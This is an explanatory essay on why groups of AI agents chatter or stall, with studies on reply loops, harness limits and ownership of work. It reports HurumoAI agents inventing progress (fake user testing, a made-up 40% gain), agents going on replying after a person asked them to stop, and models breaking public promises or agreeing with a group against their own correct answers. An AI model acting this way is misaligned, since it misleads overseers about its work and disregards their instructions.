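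Cash was agreeable about business as well. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Petersson's cofounder, Axel Backlund, describes a typical exchange in which Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation and Cash agreed to make an exception. After enough discussion, the two agents held the same opinion.

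Anthropic suspects that many of the models' problems came from their training to be helpful. It writes that they made business decisions from something like the perspective of "a friend who just wants to be nice". Anthropic uses this to explain bad deals but does not apply it to the nightly chats. Petersson does apply it to them, but only as a hypothesis. On this account, the models remain helpful assistants "deep down", however hard Andon prompts them to be something else. After hours of conversation, their context (the text they can read at once) contains mostly their own messages and little from outside, and they drift back to the behavior they were trained for.

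Anthropic eventually stopped the chats with "more aggressive prompting", so the models could behave differently without retraining. If chat training is to blame, it must set a default that instructions can override. This claim is weaker than Petersson's but more plausible.

The chats may also have done the shop very little harm. Backlund complains about wasted tokens, but most customers were presumably asleep at the time. The shop's finances improved during this phase, although Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager. Clothius, an agent that designed and sold merchandise, was a better addition than the manager. Anthropic credits this partly to the clear separation between its job and Claudius's. That separation concerns how the group was organised and has little to do with training.

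### "Spiritual bliss" in the Claude 4 tests

Anthropic compares the shop's nightly chats to a result in its system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' behaviour and safety tests. Researchers at Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a task, in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The copies usually moved from greetings to questions about consciousness, then to profuse thanks, and often to spiritual poetry, emoji and descriptions of silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, almost 96 times on average. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into, and said it had emerged without intentional training.

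The two copies had no task to neglect, so a more relevant result comes from automated safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role. About 13% of those conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by describing encrypted networks and cryptocurrency laundering but ended with fragments of Zen. Some of the tasks were harmful, so abandoning them was not always a loss. Still, the result shows that giving a model a task does not always keep the conversation on it.

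When Anthropic gave the copies in open conversation a way to end it, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the poetry and silence. A chat-trained model can therefore end a conversation if the harness allows it, so the lack of an exit is at least part of the explanation.

One theory is that the conversations escalate because each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner's. Ko and Geiping cite Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* for this idea. If each reply were 5% warmer than the last, for example, the warmth would more than quadruple over 30 replies. Chat training would then need to supply only a very small bias, perhaps too small to notice in a conversation with a person, who would change the subject.

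It is less clear that chat training gives models a positive bias in general. Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed a Llama 3.1 base model and Meta's chat-trained version about the nature of the world. The chat version described the world as less good, less safe and less alive. This was only one pair of models answering survey questions, and a model can describe the world negatively and still be warm to its partner. But the result is evidence against the idea that chat training makes a model blissful about everything. In the same study, several other models still reached the bliss state when copies of them talked to each other for 60 messages.

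Conversations between copies of a chat-trained model also develop differently depending on the model. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. By the end, the copies of each model had settled into a characteristic style, even when the researchers did not assign them opposing sides. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later Anthropic tests, lists consciousness as the most common subject for Claude Sonnet 4 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. All of these models have had chat training, so it alone cannot determine what the copies talk about, but it could still explain why they keep answering each other.

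### Taking away the assistant's role

If the assistant's role keeps agents talking, removing that role should change what they do. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) removed it from six agents that ran for about twelve weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The agents had no assigned task, but they had a budget to live on, accounts on various websites and a shared Discord server. The researchers wanted to see whether the agents could sustain themselves.

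OpenClaw's standard prompt described the agent as a "personal assistant", told it to have no independent goals and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. At first, almost all the agents' Discord messages counted as reactions because someone had written in the previous 15 minutes. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels in the agents' own records from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Spontaneous messages then rose steeply.

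This fits the idea that the assistant's role makes agents wait for requests, but it is much weaker evidence that the role prevents work. The researchers counted messages, so the increase they found was in talk, and they had just deleted an instruction to be quiet. They also merged each agent's separate chat sessions into one record and kept adding tools and processes throughout the experiment. Masumori and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the agents' own development from those of the new framing. In May they gave the agents a basic income of $15 a day, after which the total number of messages fell but the spontaneous share stayed high.

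The experiment also left the models' chat training intact, changing only the agents' prompts and software. The agents ran on commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and on one open model. They produced things without being asked, including music, games and a book of essays that sold one copy for $5. But Masumori and colleagues found that a model that competently solves assigned problems is markedly worse at finding useful problems for itself. One would expect this of a system trained to answer requests, although people also find it hard to identify good problems.

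### What developers tell their models

The companies that train these models publish advice on getting them to finish their work, and much of it addresses the habits described above. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to its current models, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. It suggests prompting the model to "bias towards action", persist until the task is complete, and take the remaining steps itself when it is about to end its turn with a plan, a suggestion or a request for a routine decision. Another suggested prompt is an instruction not to stop after describing what it could do.

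OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, is more drastic. It tells developers to remove any instruction to announce a plan at the start or give status updates along the way, because these "can cause the model to stop abruptly" before the work is done. An update without a tool call ends the turn, so talk can directly end work. A later passage in the same guide limits the warning about updates to earlier Codex models and allows developers to prompt for updates from GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, so the problem may have been shrinking by then.

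The guide's sample prompt also has a "promise discipline" rule that the model should not commit to tests or large revisions unless it will do them now. Another rule is that it should never finish with only a plan unless the user asked for one.

Companies do have a reason to want some of this talk. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a plan and progress updates while it used tools, so that users could follow what it was doing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends a short opening message because users notice how long they wait for the first visible response. In a group of agents, nobody is watching, and these messages take up space in the other agents' contexts.

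Some failures to act have causes other than a preference for talk. *Official Claude Prompting*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's advice, quotes a warning that when a user asks Claude whether it can suggest changes, it may suggest them without making them. The model is taking the request literally, and Anthropic offers a prompt that makes action the default. Waiting can also be the right choice. OpenAI urges its model to persist but also tells it to check with the user before doing anything destructive or irreversible.

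These guides show that developers met the problem often enough to write standard remedies for it. They give no failure rates, and they mostly concern an agent working for a person. OpenAI still recommends such prompts for models built to work on long tasks, which shows that the habit has outlasted the spread of task training. Newer models may need less instruction overall. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of the prompt in Claude Code for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But a group of agents could pass coding tests while sending far too many messages.

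A prompt may also work for only part of a conversation. In the MATS study, the researcher told two copies of GPT-5.2 not to design systems, frameworks or decision trees and to talk as a person would. They began naturally, but by turn 22 they were building a branching decision procedure again. When the researcher used the same prompt but gave them climbing as a subject, they kept talking about climbing. This small experiment suggests that a prohibition works better when the agents have something else to do.

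### Comparing versions of one model

Andon's experience gives some support to the view that chat training is to blame. Petersson says that the first Claudius used a model from before reinforcement learning "really took off", and that it behaved like an assistant, fetching whatever anyone requested. Newer models do this less. Backlund adds that with a recent Sonnet model, Cash and Claudius have split the work, with Cash taking new projects and Claudius handling daily requests. But the newer models also differ in size, data and general ability, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from task training.

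A better test would compare versions of one model that differ only in their training. Olmo makes this possible because its developers released copies saved at successive stages of training. The paper *models have some pretty funny attractor states* comes close to such a test by running the same 30-turn self-conversations on saved copies of two Olmo models, five for each copy.

| Stage of training | What the copies did in conversation |
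|---|---|
| SFT, Instruct model | Repeated empty assistant phrases, locked in by turns 2 to 11 |
| SFT, Think model | At one midway point, all five conversations became word-for-word loops |
| DPO | More varied, including programming tutorials and stories that advanced |
| Early reinforcement learning, Think model | The richest content, including physics and biology |
| Later reinforcement learning, Think model | Four of five conversations ended in meditative phrases |

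The SFT results are the best evidence for the view. After learning to imitate an assistant, but before any preference training, the copies repeatedly thanked each other for their kind offers and said they were ready to help, in wording that obviously came from the assistant dialogues.

The later stages fit this view less well. Conversations became more varied with DPO, whereas the loops should have got worse if people's preferences made models chatter. Rewarding correct answers in the last stage did not end the habit either. The copies talked about science for a while and then, with more training, reassured each other that they were present and waiting. Two of the five conversations in the released Think model ended this way. Five conversations per version is a small sample. Each stage also builds on the one before, so the effect of DPO on a model without SFT remains unknown.

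The author leans towards a different explanation. A long conversation between two copies of a model looks unlike anything in chat training, so the model may stop playing the assistant's role and revert to the base model's tendency to repeat text. Early SFT versions did repeat themselves more crudely than later ones, which supports this. If so, the phrases come from chat training, but the repetition comes from too little of that training or from its failure to hold in unfamiliar situations. Petersson hypothesizes nearly the opposite, that agents return to the assistant's role as they talk. Both processes would produce a loop of polite phrases, so transcripts alone may not be enough to tell which explanation is right.

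The Olmo copies also could not have chosen work over talk, since they had no tools and no task. To test the view properly, a researcher could give groups built from each version the same goal, tools, prompt and action budget, then measure the time to the first task action and the number of idle rounds. In a second set of runs, the researcher could put the text of other agents' messages in a file instead, to see whether the agents respond to the content or to its position as a user's request. If the versions with more task training started work sooner, the case that chat training causes the delay would be much stronger.

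Even if chat training does reward talk, it could not explain every difference between agents. In the Village's first fundraiser, GPT-4.1 wrote documents that nobody used while Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money, although both had had chat training.

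## The view that tools, triggers and stopping rules are at fault

A model can act only through the tools in its harness, and it runs only when the harness starts it. Some stalls may therefore come from the harness, whatever habits the model learned in training. An agent that lacks the tool it needs for a task can still write about the task. If every message starts every agent, one remark can draw dozens of replies, and without a stopping rule the replies may continue until the money runs out.

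This view also explains the mixture of idleness and chatter that others attribute to chat training. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up with agents. In *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he says that agents "just sit there unless you trigger them". Once he had given them triggers, they triggered each other and he struggled to make them stop.

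Ratliff also gives a reason to doubt some of the evidence that chat training is at fault. He points out that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what agents do, and that Anthropic has not published the full prompts from its vending experiments. A single mention of philosophy in a prompt might eventually steer agents toward the subject. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the shop agents' talk about transcendence came from the models and how much from their instructions.

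### When an agent can only talk

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a spreadsheet, but the harness has no spreadsheet tool. The agent can still promise the spreadsheet, discuss its columns with a colleague and report progress on it. If a tool existed but failed, it would usually return an error, which would enter the agent's history and might lead it to try something else. With no tool to return an error, the agent may have no sign that anything is wrong.

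The Village's agents had no ready way to phone a venue, and Anthropic's shop did better after the company added tools and procedures. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Agents of Chaos* when they gave six agents their own virtual machines, email and a chat server. The agents often got stuck during setup, and the researchers had to install a mail program and parts of the browser tool by hand. The timers that should have started the agents also failed frequently, and to an observer, an agent whose timer never fires looks the same as one with no initiative.

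### How one message becomes a hundred

A reply loop can start even when every tool works. Suppose that n agents share a channel, every message starts all of them except its sender, and each answers with probability p, independently of the others. A message then draws R = p(n − 1) replies on average. Each of those replies draws another R, so the expected total, including the first message, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

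as long as R is below 1. If R is above 1, the expected total has no limit and the exchange may never die out. The same threshold determines whether a disease can keep spreading when each case infects R other people.

With five agents and p = 0.2, R is 0.8 and the average exchange lasts five messages. If p rises to 0.3, R is 1.2. The exchange may still end early if all the agents happen to stay silent. The probability q that it ends this way satisfies q = (1 − p + pq)ⁿ⁻¹, which gives about 60% here. In the other 40% of cases, only an outside limit can end it. After 18 rounds of replies, the average total is about 155 messages.

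| Agents | Chance that each answers | R | Average total of messages | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | no limit | 40% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | no limit | 78% |

The last row has the same p as the second but twice as many agents. A developer could test a small group, see short, polite exchanges, and then get a runaway one by adding agents without changing the prompt. The threshold for p is 1/(n − 1), which is 1/4 for five agents and 1/19 for twenty.

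Real exchanges are more complicated than this. An agent may read several messages at once and send a single reply, and p can fall as the agents run out of things to say or rise as they encourage each other. Copies of one model also tend to all answer or all stay silent, which makes the length of an exchange harder to predict.

The developer decides how many agents each message triggers, while p depends on both the model and its instructions. Chat training could raise p by making models less likely to leave a message unanswered. But if the harness lets only one agent answer each message, R can't exceed 1, even if that agent always replies.

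A request to stop can restart the exchange because it is also a message. When a person posts it, all five agents run, since none of them sent it. If p stays at 0.3, the request draws 1.5 replies on average, with only a 17% chance that nobody answers and a 47% chance that the replies never end. The agents may become less likely to answer once they have read the request, but p has to fall far enough to offset the new trigger. An agent that replies "Understood, I'll stop" has given the others another message to answer. Pausing the agents through the harness is safer because it sends them nothing.

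### Ratliff's start-up

Ratliff began building his company, HurumoAI, in June 2025 with help from Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher. The company had no product yet, but it had five agents: Kyle, the chief executive; Megan, who ran sales and marketing; Ash, the head of technology; Jennifer, who ran human resources; and Tyler, a junior salesman.

He describes the setup in *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), an episode of his podcast Shell Game. On Lindy AI, the platform he used, an email or Slack message started a fixed sequence. The agent decided whether the message needed a response. If it did, the agent consulted its memory, used whatever tools it had, sent a reply and added a summary of the exchange to its memory. An agent could therefore choose to do nothing, but any reply it sent could trigger the other agents.

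The agents' memories were ordinary documents, and Kyle's eventually ran to about 300 pages. They also kept whatever the agents made up. Kyle said on a call that it had gone to Stanford, the claim went into its memory, and from then on Kyle repeated it as fact.

The agents also invented progress. They called Ratliff to report user testing that had never taken place. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, Ash once gave a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40% when no development work had happened. Ratliff estimates in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. The harness made the damage worse by storing the agent's own account of its work, although it did not cause the model to invent user testing. A log of tool calls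 would have been harder to falsify.

The best-known incident began one Monday in a Slack channel for small talk. Ratliff asked what everyone had done at the weekend, and several agents claimed to have gone hiking near San Francisco. He joked that this sounded like "an offsite in the making", or company trip. Kyle suggested combining hikes with strategic planning. Ash proposed brainstorming on a morning hike, Tyler wanted a poll to choose the dates, and Kyle added code reviews at scenic viewpoints and a shared document of routes.

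Ratliff tried to calm things down by giving one agent, Kyle, the specific job of making a spreadsheet of the options. Kyle agreed at once. When Tyler asked Kyle how it was coming along, Ratliff reminded Tyler that junior employees shouldn't pester the chief executive. Kyle never produced the spreadsheet because Ratliff had forgotten to give the agents the ability to make one.

He then logged off to work. When he came back two hours later, the agents had exchanged more than 150 messages about the trip, some of them several paragraphs long. He begged them to stop, but every plea started them again. One agent acknowledged that he had asked for a pause and, in the same message, offered to help with logistics. They stopped only when they had used up the $30 of credit in the account. Rock-Torcivia writes that Ratliff shut them down, but Ratliff says he was unable to.

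All the faults in the harness contributed. The agents had no tool for their one task, each message could trigger all of them, and only the account balance limited their replies. But they averaged little more than one message a minute. If all five had answered every message, four rounds would have produced 340 replies, so the agents must often have stayed silent, or the platform must have been slow. An exchange can use up its budget even when R is only slightly above 1.

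But the talk displaced very little work, because the company had not yet chosen a product and Ratliff was still testing the system. So the incident is better evidence of how a reply loop keeps going than of talk crowding out action. Ratliff also found that the agents wasted credit on polite replies to spam and product announcements, and sometimes on answering their own messages as if someone else had written them.

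### Limiting who speaks, and how often

After the incident, Ratliff found it almost impossible to hold a meeting of more than two agents without another flood of replies. Bohacek wrote a script that called on the agents in order, so they no longer decided when to speak. Ratliff chose the topic, the participants and the number of turns. He could also tell the agents to reach a conclusion before their turns ran out, so the meeting would not end in the middle of an idea.

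Such a limit caps the number of messages whatever the value of R and makes the cost predictable. A meeting of four agents with eight turns cost 40 cents, so $30 would have paid for 75 such meetings. After about a dozen meetings, the agents agreed on a logo, a brain with a chameleon among its circuits, and then wrote a specification for the company's website.

The limit did not improve what the agents wrote. According to Shell Game, they still wasted turns complimenting each other's ideas and sometimes their own. A compliment does more harm in a short meeting than in one with no limit, because it uses up a turn that another agent needed.

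Ratliff later instructed the agents, in their prompts, to contribute only once or twice to each conversation outside meetings. If five agents obey that rule, they can send at most ten replies. To obey it, though, each agent has to recognise that it is still in the same conversation and remember how often it has spoken. A counter in the harness would track this more reliably.

Other harnesses control the trigger instead. In the group chat of Swarms, a toolkit for building groups of agents, each agent proposes a message and bids to speak with a score between 0 and 1. The software adjusts the scores to account for who has spoken recently, then chooses one speaker. Messages can't multiply under this rule, but the conversation can continue as long as any agent keeps bidding. In OpenClaw, the platform that Shapira and colleagues used, an agent with nothing to do at a timed check-in gives a fixed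 reply, which the software discards before any other agent sees it.

However, the Swarms documentation warns that a broken agent looks the same from outside as one that has chosen not to speak, and the software displays a prominent warning if all the agents are silent on the first turn. If a developer tightens the rules too far, the agents may stop talking but still stall, without anyone noticing.

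Tangermann reports in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos* that HurumoAI's agents had a working prototype after three months. Their app, Sloth Surf, sends an agent to browse for people who are about to waste time online, then emails them a summary. Ratliff says that thousands of people use it and that he wrote none of the code.

The agents could also work quickly on a well-defined request. When Ratliff asked Kyle to find investors interested in AI and write to them, Kyle would search the web, compile a list and send the emails within about 15 minutes. Some emails went to wrong addresses, but nobody had to guide Kyle through the steps.

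Rock-Torcivia attributes the agents' useful work to a highly structured environment, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new rules. Ratliff also often switched models, gained experience and continued to direct the company, and Tangermann notes that it is unclear how much the agents needed him. The agents' success shows that agents prone to reply loops can also finish things.

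### Missing limits in published code

The search by Hou and colleagues, which found 68 unlimited loops in 6,549 projects, gives a better idea of how common such faults are than one start-up can. Each project was a Python application built with one of eight agent frameworks and had at least one star on GitHub. The researchers' program reads the source code without running it. It maps which model calls, tool calls and agents can lead to which others, then picks out cycles that could repeat a costly step or keep adding to the history. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A cap on one agent's turns doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.

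The scan produced 340 candidates. A language model helped reduce these to 74, and two of the researchers checked each one by hand. The 68 they confirmed included 17 cases of unlimited retries, 16 of unlimited tool use and 14 of conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

Some harnesses prompt the model to keep going. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responded to an empty answer from the model by adding the instruction "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The major frameworks include settings to prevent this, but developers can leave them out, disable them or apply them to the wrong part of the program.

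The faults affected only 47 projects, about 0.7% of those searched, and only 13 (0.2%) had unlimited conversations between agents. The true rate could be higher, since a scan can miss faults and projects with a single agent can't have conversations between agents. Hou and colleagues also excluded any lack of progress that can't be detected from the code, so a group with a limit of 500 turns would not count as faulty even if it used them all without making progress.

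The scan identifies loops that could run indefinitely but does not show that they did. Field evidence of very long exchanges also needs care, since Shapira and colleagues corrected their account of a nine-day exchange between agents to say that a user had kept prompting it.

### Repetition and redesign in MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of what groups actually did. They collected more than 200 runs from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. The types fall into three categories:

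| Category of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Specification: the design of the task, roles and stopping rules | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents: for example, failing to ask for clarification | 36.94% |
| Verification: stopping too early or checking the result badly | 21.30% |

The most common type of failure was repeating a step, at 17.14%. Not recognising the conditions for stopping accounted for another 9.82%. Cemri and colleagues put both types in the specification category. Together they make up about 27% of the failures, and they look like the kind that better stopping rules might prevent.

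That figure probably overstates the stalls caused by the harness. A repeated step may be a tool call instead of a message, and a weak model may repeat itself even when the developer has specified the task perfectly. When three annotators first labelled the same five runs, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.88 after they revised the definitions over several rounds. They could then recognise a repeated step consistently, but their agreement doesn't establish what caused the repetition.

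Cemri and colleagues tried to reduce failures by clarifying the agents' roles and changing how the systems were organised. These changes brought a gain of 15.6% in ChatDev, where agents play the staff of a software company. The models had not changed, so the design around them must have been part of the problem. But many runs still failed, and they concluded that simple fixes are not enough. They compare these systems to organisations that fail even though their members are capable.

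So the result supports the broad view that the whole design of the group matters more than it supports the narrow view that the developer only has to add a missing tool and a step limit. The gain was also in task success, which doesn't measure how much less time the agents wasted on talk.

### Agents with working tools and limits

Agents with suitable tools and sensible limits still often spend effort on useless messages, which suggests that the harness is not the whole explanation. Ratliff's agents traded compliments in meetings with a fixed number of turns. In CooperBench, agents with working tools and a cap of 100 actions spent up to about a fifth of them on messages without completing more tasks.

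Fixing the problem in one channel may also leave it in another. HurumoAI later took on a human intern, Julia, and Rock-Torcivia reports that Jennifer once sent her 11 Slack messages in a minute, repeatedly asking what was up or how work was treating her. This was evidently a glitch, and a limit on messages per minute would have stopped it. But developers have to foresee such cases one at a time, which Ratliff describes as one of the main difficulties of working with agents.

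Some apparent counterexamples do involve the harness. In the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, the agent that repeated its standing-by notice for 13 rounds didn't need a message from another agent to start it. The software ran every agent in every round, so even an agent with no work left could write something each time. Letting an agent drop out until its subtask was ready would probably have removed most of the notices. But a shared harness can't explain why GPT-4.1 wrote unused documents in the Village while Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised money.

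Ratliff puts only part of the blame on triggers, which determine when an agent responds. He also blames training, which makes agents inclined to do what they are asked. When his interviewer on Clearer Thinking suggested that the agents were still helpful assistants despite their roles, he agreed. He had found that they would try to carry out almost any suggestion that arrived by email, without considering whether the company should do it.

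Software faults less easily explain the behavior of the agents studied by Shapira and colleagues. These agents had unrestricted access to the command line and could edit their own instructions. Every 30 minutes, a timer was supposed to start each agent and have it work through a checklist, which the agent could write itself. An agent could have listed the steps towards its goal and completed a few at each check-in. The agents rarely or never did this, and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own.

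Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the broken timers may have been partly responsible. But the agents had the means and regular occasions to act, and even after part of the timer problem was fixed during the two-week study, the researchers saw no agent organise its work this way unless a person explicitly told it to. The study was exploratory, and researchers were often trying to disrupt the agents, so it doesn't show how often other agents would behave the same way.

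## The view that no agent knows who should act or when the work is done

Suppose five agents with working email are planning an event, and one writes, "We should contact venues." A second agent agrees and suggests checking how many people each venue holds. A third proposes a budget, a fourth drafts a template for the email, and the fifth starts a spreadsheet to track replies. Each step is sensible, but "we" could mean any of the five, so every agent can help with the search and leave the first email to someone else.

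On this view, the work lacks an *owner*, the one agent responsible for carrying it out. It also lacks a *completion signal*, a way to check that the work is done without relying on the agents' opinions. A booking confirmation would show that the venue search was over, but nothing comparable shows that the preparations are good enough to start writing to venues. If this view is right, even capable agents with good tools will stall.

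### The volunteer's dilemma

Psychologists speak of diffusion of responsibility when each bystander to an emergency leaves the helping to somebody else. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game in which each of n players decides whether to act. If at least one player acts, every player gains b, but each player who acts loses c, which is less than b. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything. Each player would rather someone else acted, but would act if nobody else were going to.

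In the game's symmetric equilibrium, every player abstains with the same probability q, and no player can do better by changing it. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who abstains gets b unless the other n − 1 players all abstain too. Players leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

All n players abstain with probability qⁿ, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If a player who acts gives up a fifth of what each player gains, c/b is 0.2 and the chances that nobody acts are as follows.

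| Players | Each abstains | Nobody acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 51% |

The chance that nobody acts rises with group size, but at this cost it never exceeds 20%. Even a group of ten players is three times as likely to duplicate the work as to neglect it. A group in which no one owns the task should therefore duplicate work more often than it leaves work undone.

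The formula also applies to agents that share a goal and lose nothing themselves by acting, for example by sending an email. Suppose the agents share a single score, which rises by b if at least one of them acts and falls by c for every agent that does. If they all follow the same rule and can't coordinate, their average score is highest when each abstains with the probability q given above. They hold back to avoid duplicating each other's work, so sometimes none of them acts.

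Human groups do better than the theory predicts. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, let one player steal 50 units of money from each of the others, any of whom could pay 25 to recover everyone's money. Each victim paid 47% of the time when there were two victims and 24% of the time when there were five, but the chance that at least one paid did not fall significantly.

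In another version, acting still cost one victim 25 but cost the others 35. The others then mostly left the job to that person, who acted in 84% of cases in groups of five by rounds 11 to 15. A small visible difference settled who should act, without discussion. Copies of one model with the same prompt and tools have no such difference to go by.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, found another reason why human groups cope. Between 15% and 36% of their subjects, depending on the cost and on whether volunteers got public recognition, offered to help as soon as they could. They apparently wanted to do the good deed themselves. A large enough group of people will probably include someone like this, but copies of one model will probably either all have this inclination or all lack it.

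### Why talk may not settle it

Players in the volunteer's dilemma choose once, at the same time and without talking. Most groups of agents have none of these limits. Any of the five event planners could end the uncertainty by writing "I am emailing the library now" or by naming a colleague. When Feldhaus and Stauf (2015), in *More than words*, let one human player announce whether she intended to volunteer, the outcome became more efficient.

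But only one player could speak in that experiment. If a harness runs every agent in the same round, the agents choose their messages simultaneously, and the dilemma shifts from who should do the work to who should offer to do it. For this reason, three agents in the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues claimed the same subtask in the first round. Agents can see such a clash in the next round, but if all three then withdraw, the subtask is unclaimed again.

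An agent that volunteers must also follow through. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six games, including the volunteer's dilemma. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its choice. On average, the models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models' written reasoning showed little awareness of breaking a promise.

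That figure is a poor guide to how often teammates would let each other down. The prompt told each model to maximise its own payout, and the researchers had written the announcements themselves. Some departures from the announcements helped the group, since a model could volunteer after everyone had announced they would not. The result does show that models don't automatically treat a public statement as a commitment.

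Even when everyone knows which agent is best suited to a job, the others may not leave it to that agent. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that self-organising teams did worse than their best member, by up to 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks. They did so even when told who the expert was. Their main difficulty was making use of the expert rather than identifying it.

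Agents sometimes notice that no one is doing a job any more but only remark on it. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately included a model that kept crashing. The researchers counted 13 responses by the other agents over 21 baseline runs. In eight of these an agent only noted the absence, in two an agent took over the missing model's work, and in three the agents shared it out. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that agents are more likely to comment on a gap than to fill it.

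Models may differ a good deal in this respect. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost accuracy in groups of only two, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such effect. However, the models that did worse had often worked out the right answer and then given a wrong one to agree with the group, which is closer to flattery than to leaving the work to others.

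### Cursor's equal agents

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, encountered the ownership problem on a large scale. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company first gave all its agents equal status and a shared file where they could claim tasks, with a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same one. Agents held the locks for too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that an agent's change would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it.

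The new rule was more robust, but the group still stalled. Agents avoided hard problems in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this, because a harder task has a higher c, which makes each agent more likely to abstain. These agents were busy editing code, so their share of messages would not have revealed the problem.

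Cursor next separated planning from doing. *Planners* explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each *worker* took a task and worked on it until it was finished, without coordinating with other workers or thinking about the wider project. At the end of each cycle, a *judge* agent decided whether to continue. Lin says this solved most of the coordination problems.

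With this arrangement, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works" when announcing it in January 2026. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the company had expected imperfect code and never intended outsiders to use the browser.

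Cursor's agents still planned continuously, but the planners' output was now a list of tasks that other agents had to carry out. The new design gave every task an owner, freed workers from coordinating and added a judge. Cursor made these changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Lin gives no measurements of the equal agents' progress. He also thinks the prompts mattered more than the harness or the models. Cursor also tried an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

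### Assigned work and claimed work

In a controlled comparison, Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming subtasks, each with its own tests. In one version, the software assigned each subtask to an agent before work began. In the other, agents claimed subtasks themselves, using a list that showed at the start of each round who had claimed what.

| Median result | Assigned | Self-claimed |
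|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to a single agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |

The typical self-claiming team was slower than one agent working alone. Self-claiming teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds. The true gap is probably wider, because only self-claiming teams exceeded the limit on rounds, and the researchers repeated those runs and excluded the ones that kept failing.

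However, the assigned teams had another advantage besides clear ownership. The software gave each chain of dependent subtasks to a single agent, which spared the agents much of the coordination that such chains require. Assignment also meant that no other agent could take over from a slow one. Assigned teams typically waited 2.64 seconds per round for their slowest member, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-claiming teams.

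Agents don't necessarily need someone to assign the work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs. Agents that took turns in a fixed order and chose their own roles did 44% better than fully autonomous ones, and in groups of 16 they beat centrally coordinated agents by 14%. When agents take turns, each can see what earlier agents have taken on before it chooses. A group may therefore need only a rule for settling who does what, which a manager or a fixed order can provide.

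### Work that falls between owners

Every part of a project can have an owner while nobody is responsible for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a project manager and eight coders build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. Each coder owned one module, and nobody was responsible for the safety of the finished program.

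Programs written by teams built on Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. Teams with Mythos Preview ran the assembled program on real data less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm when they saw it.
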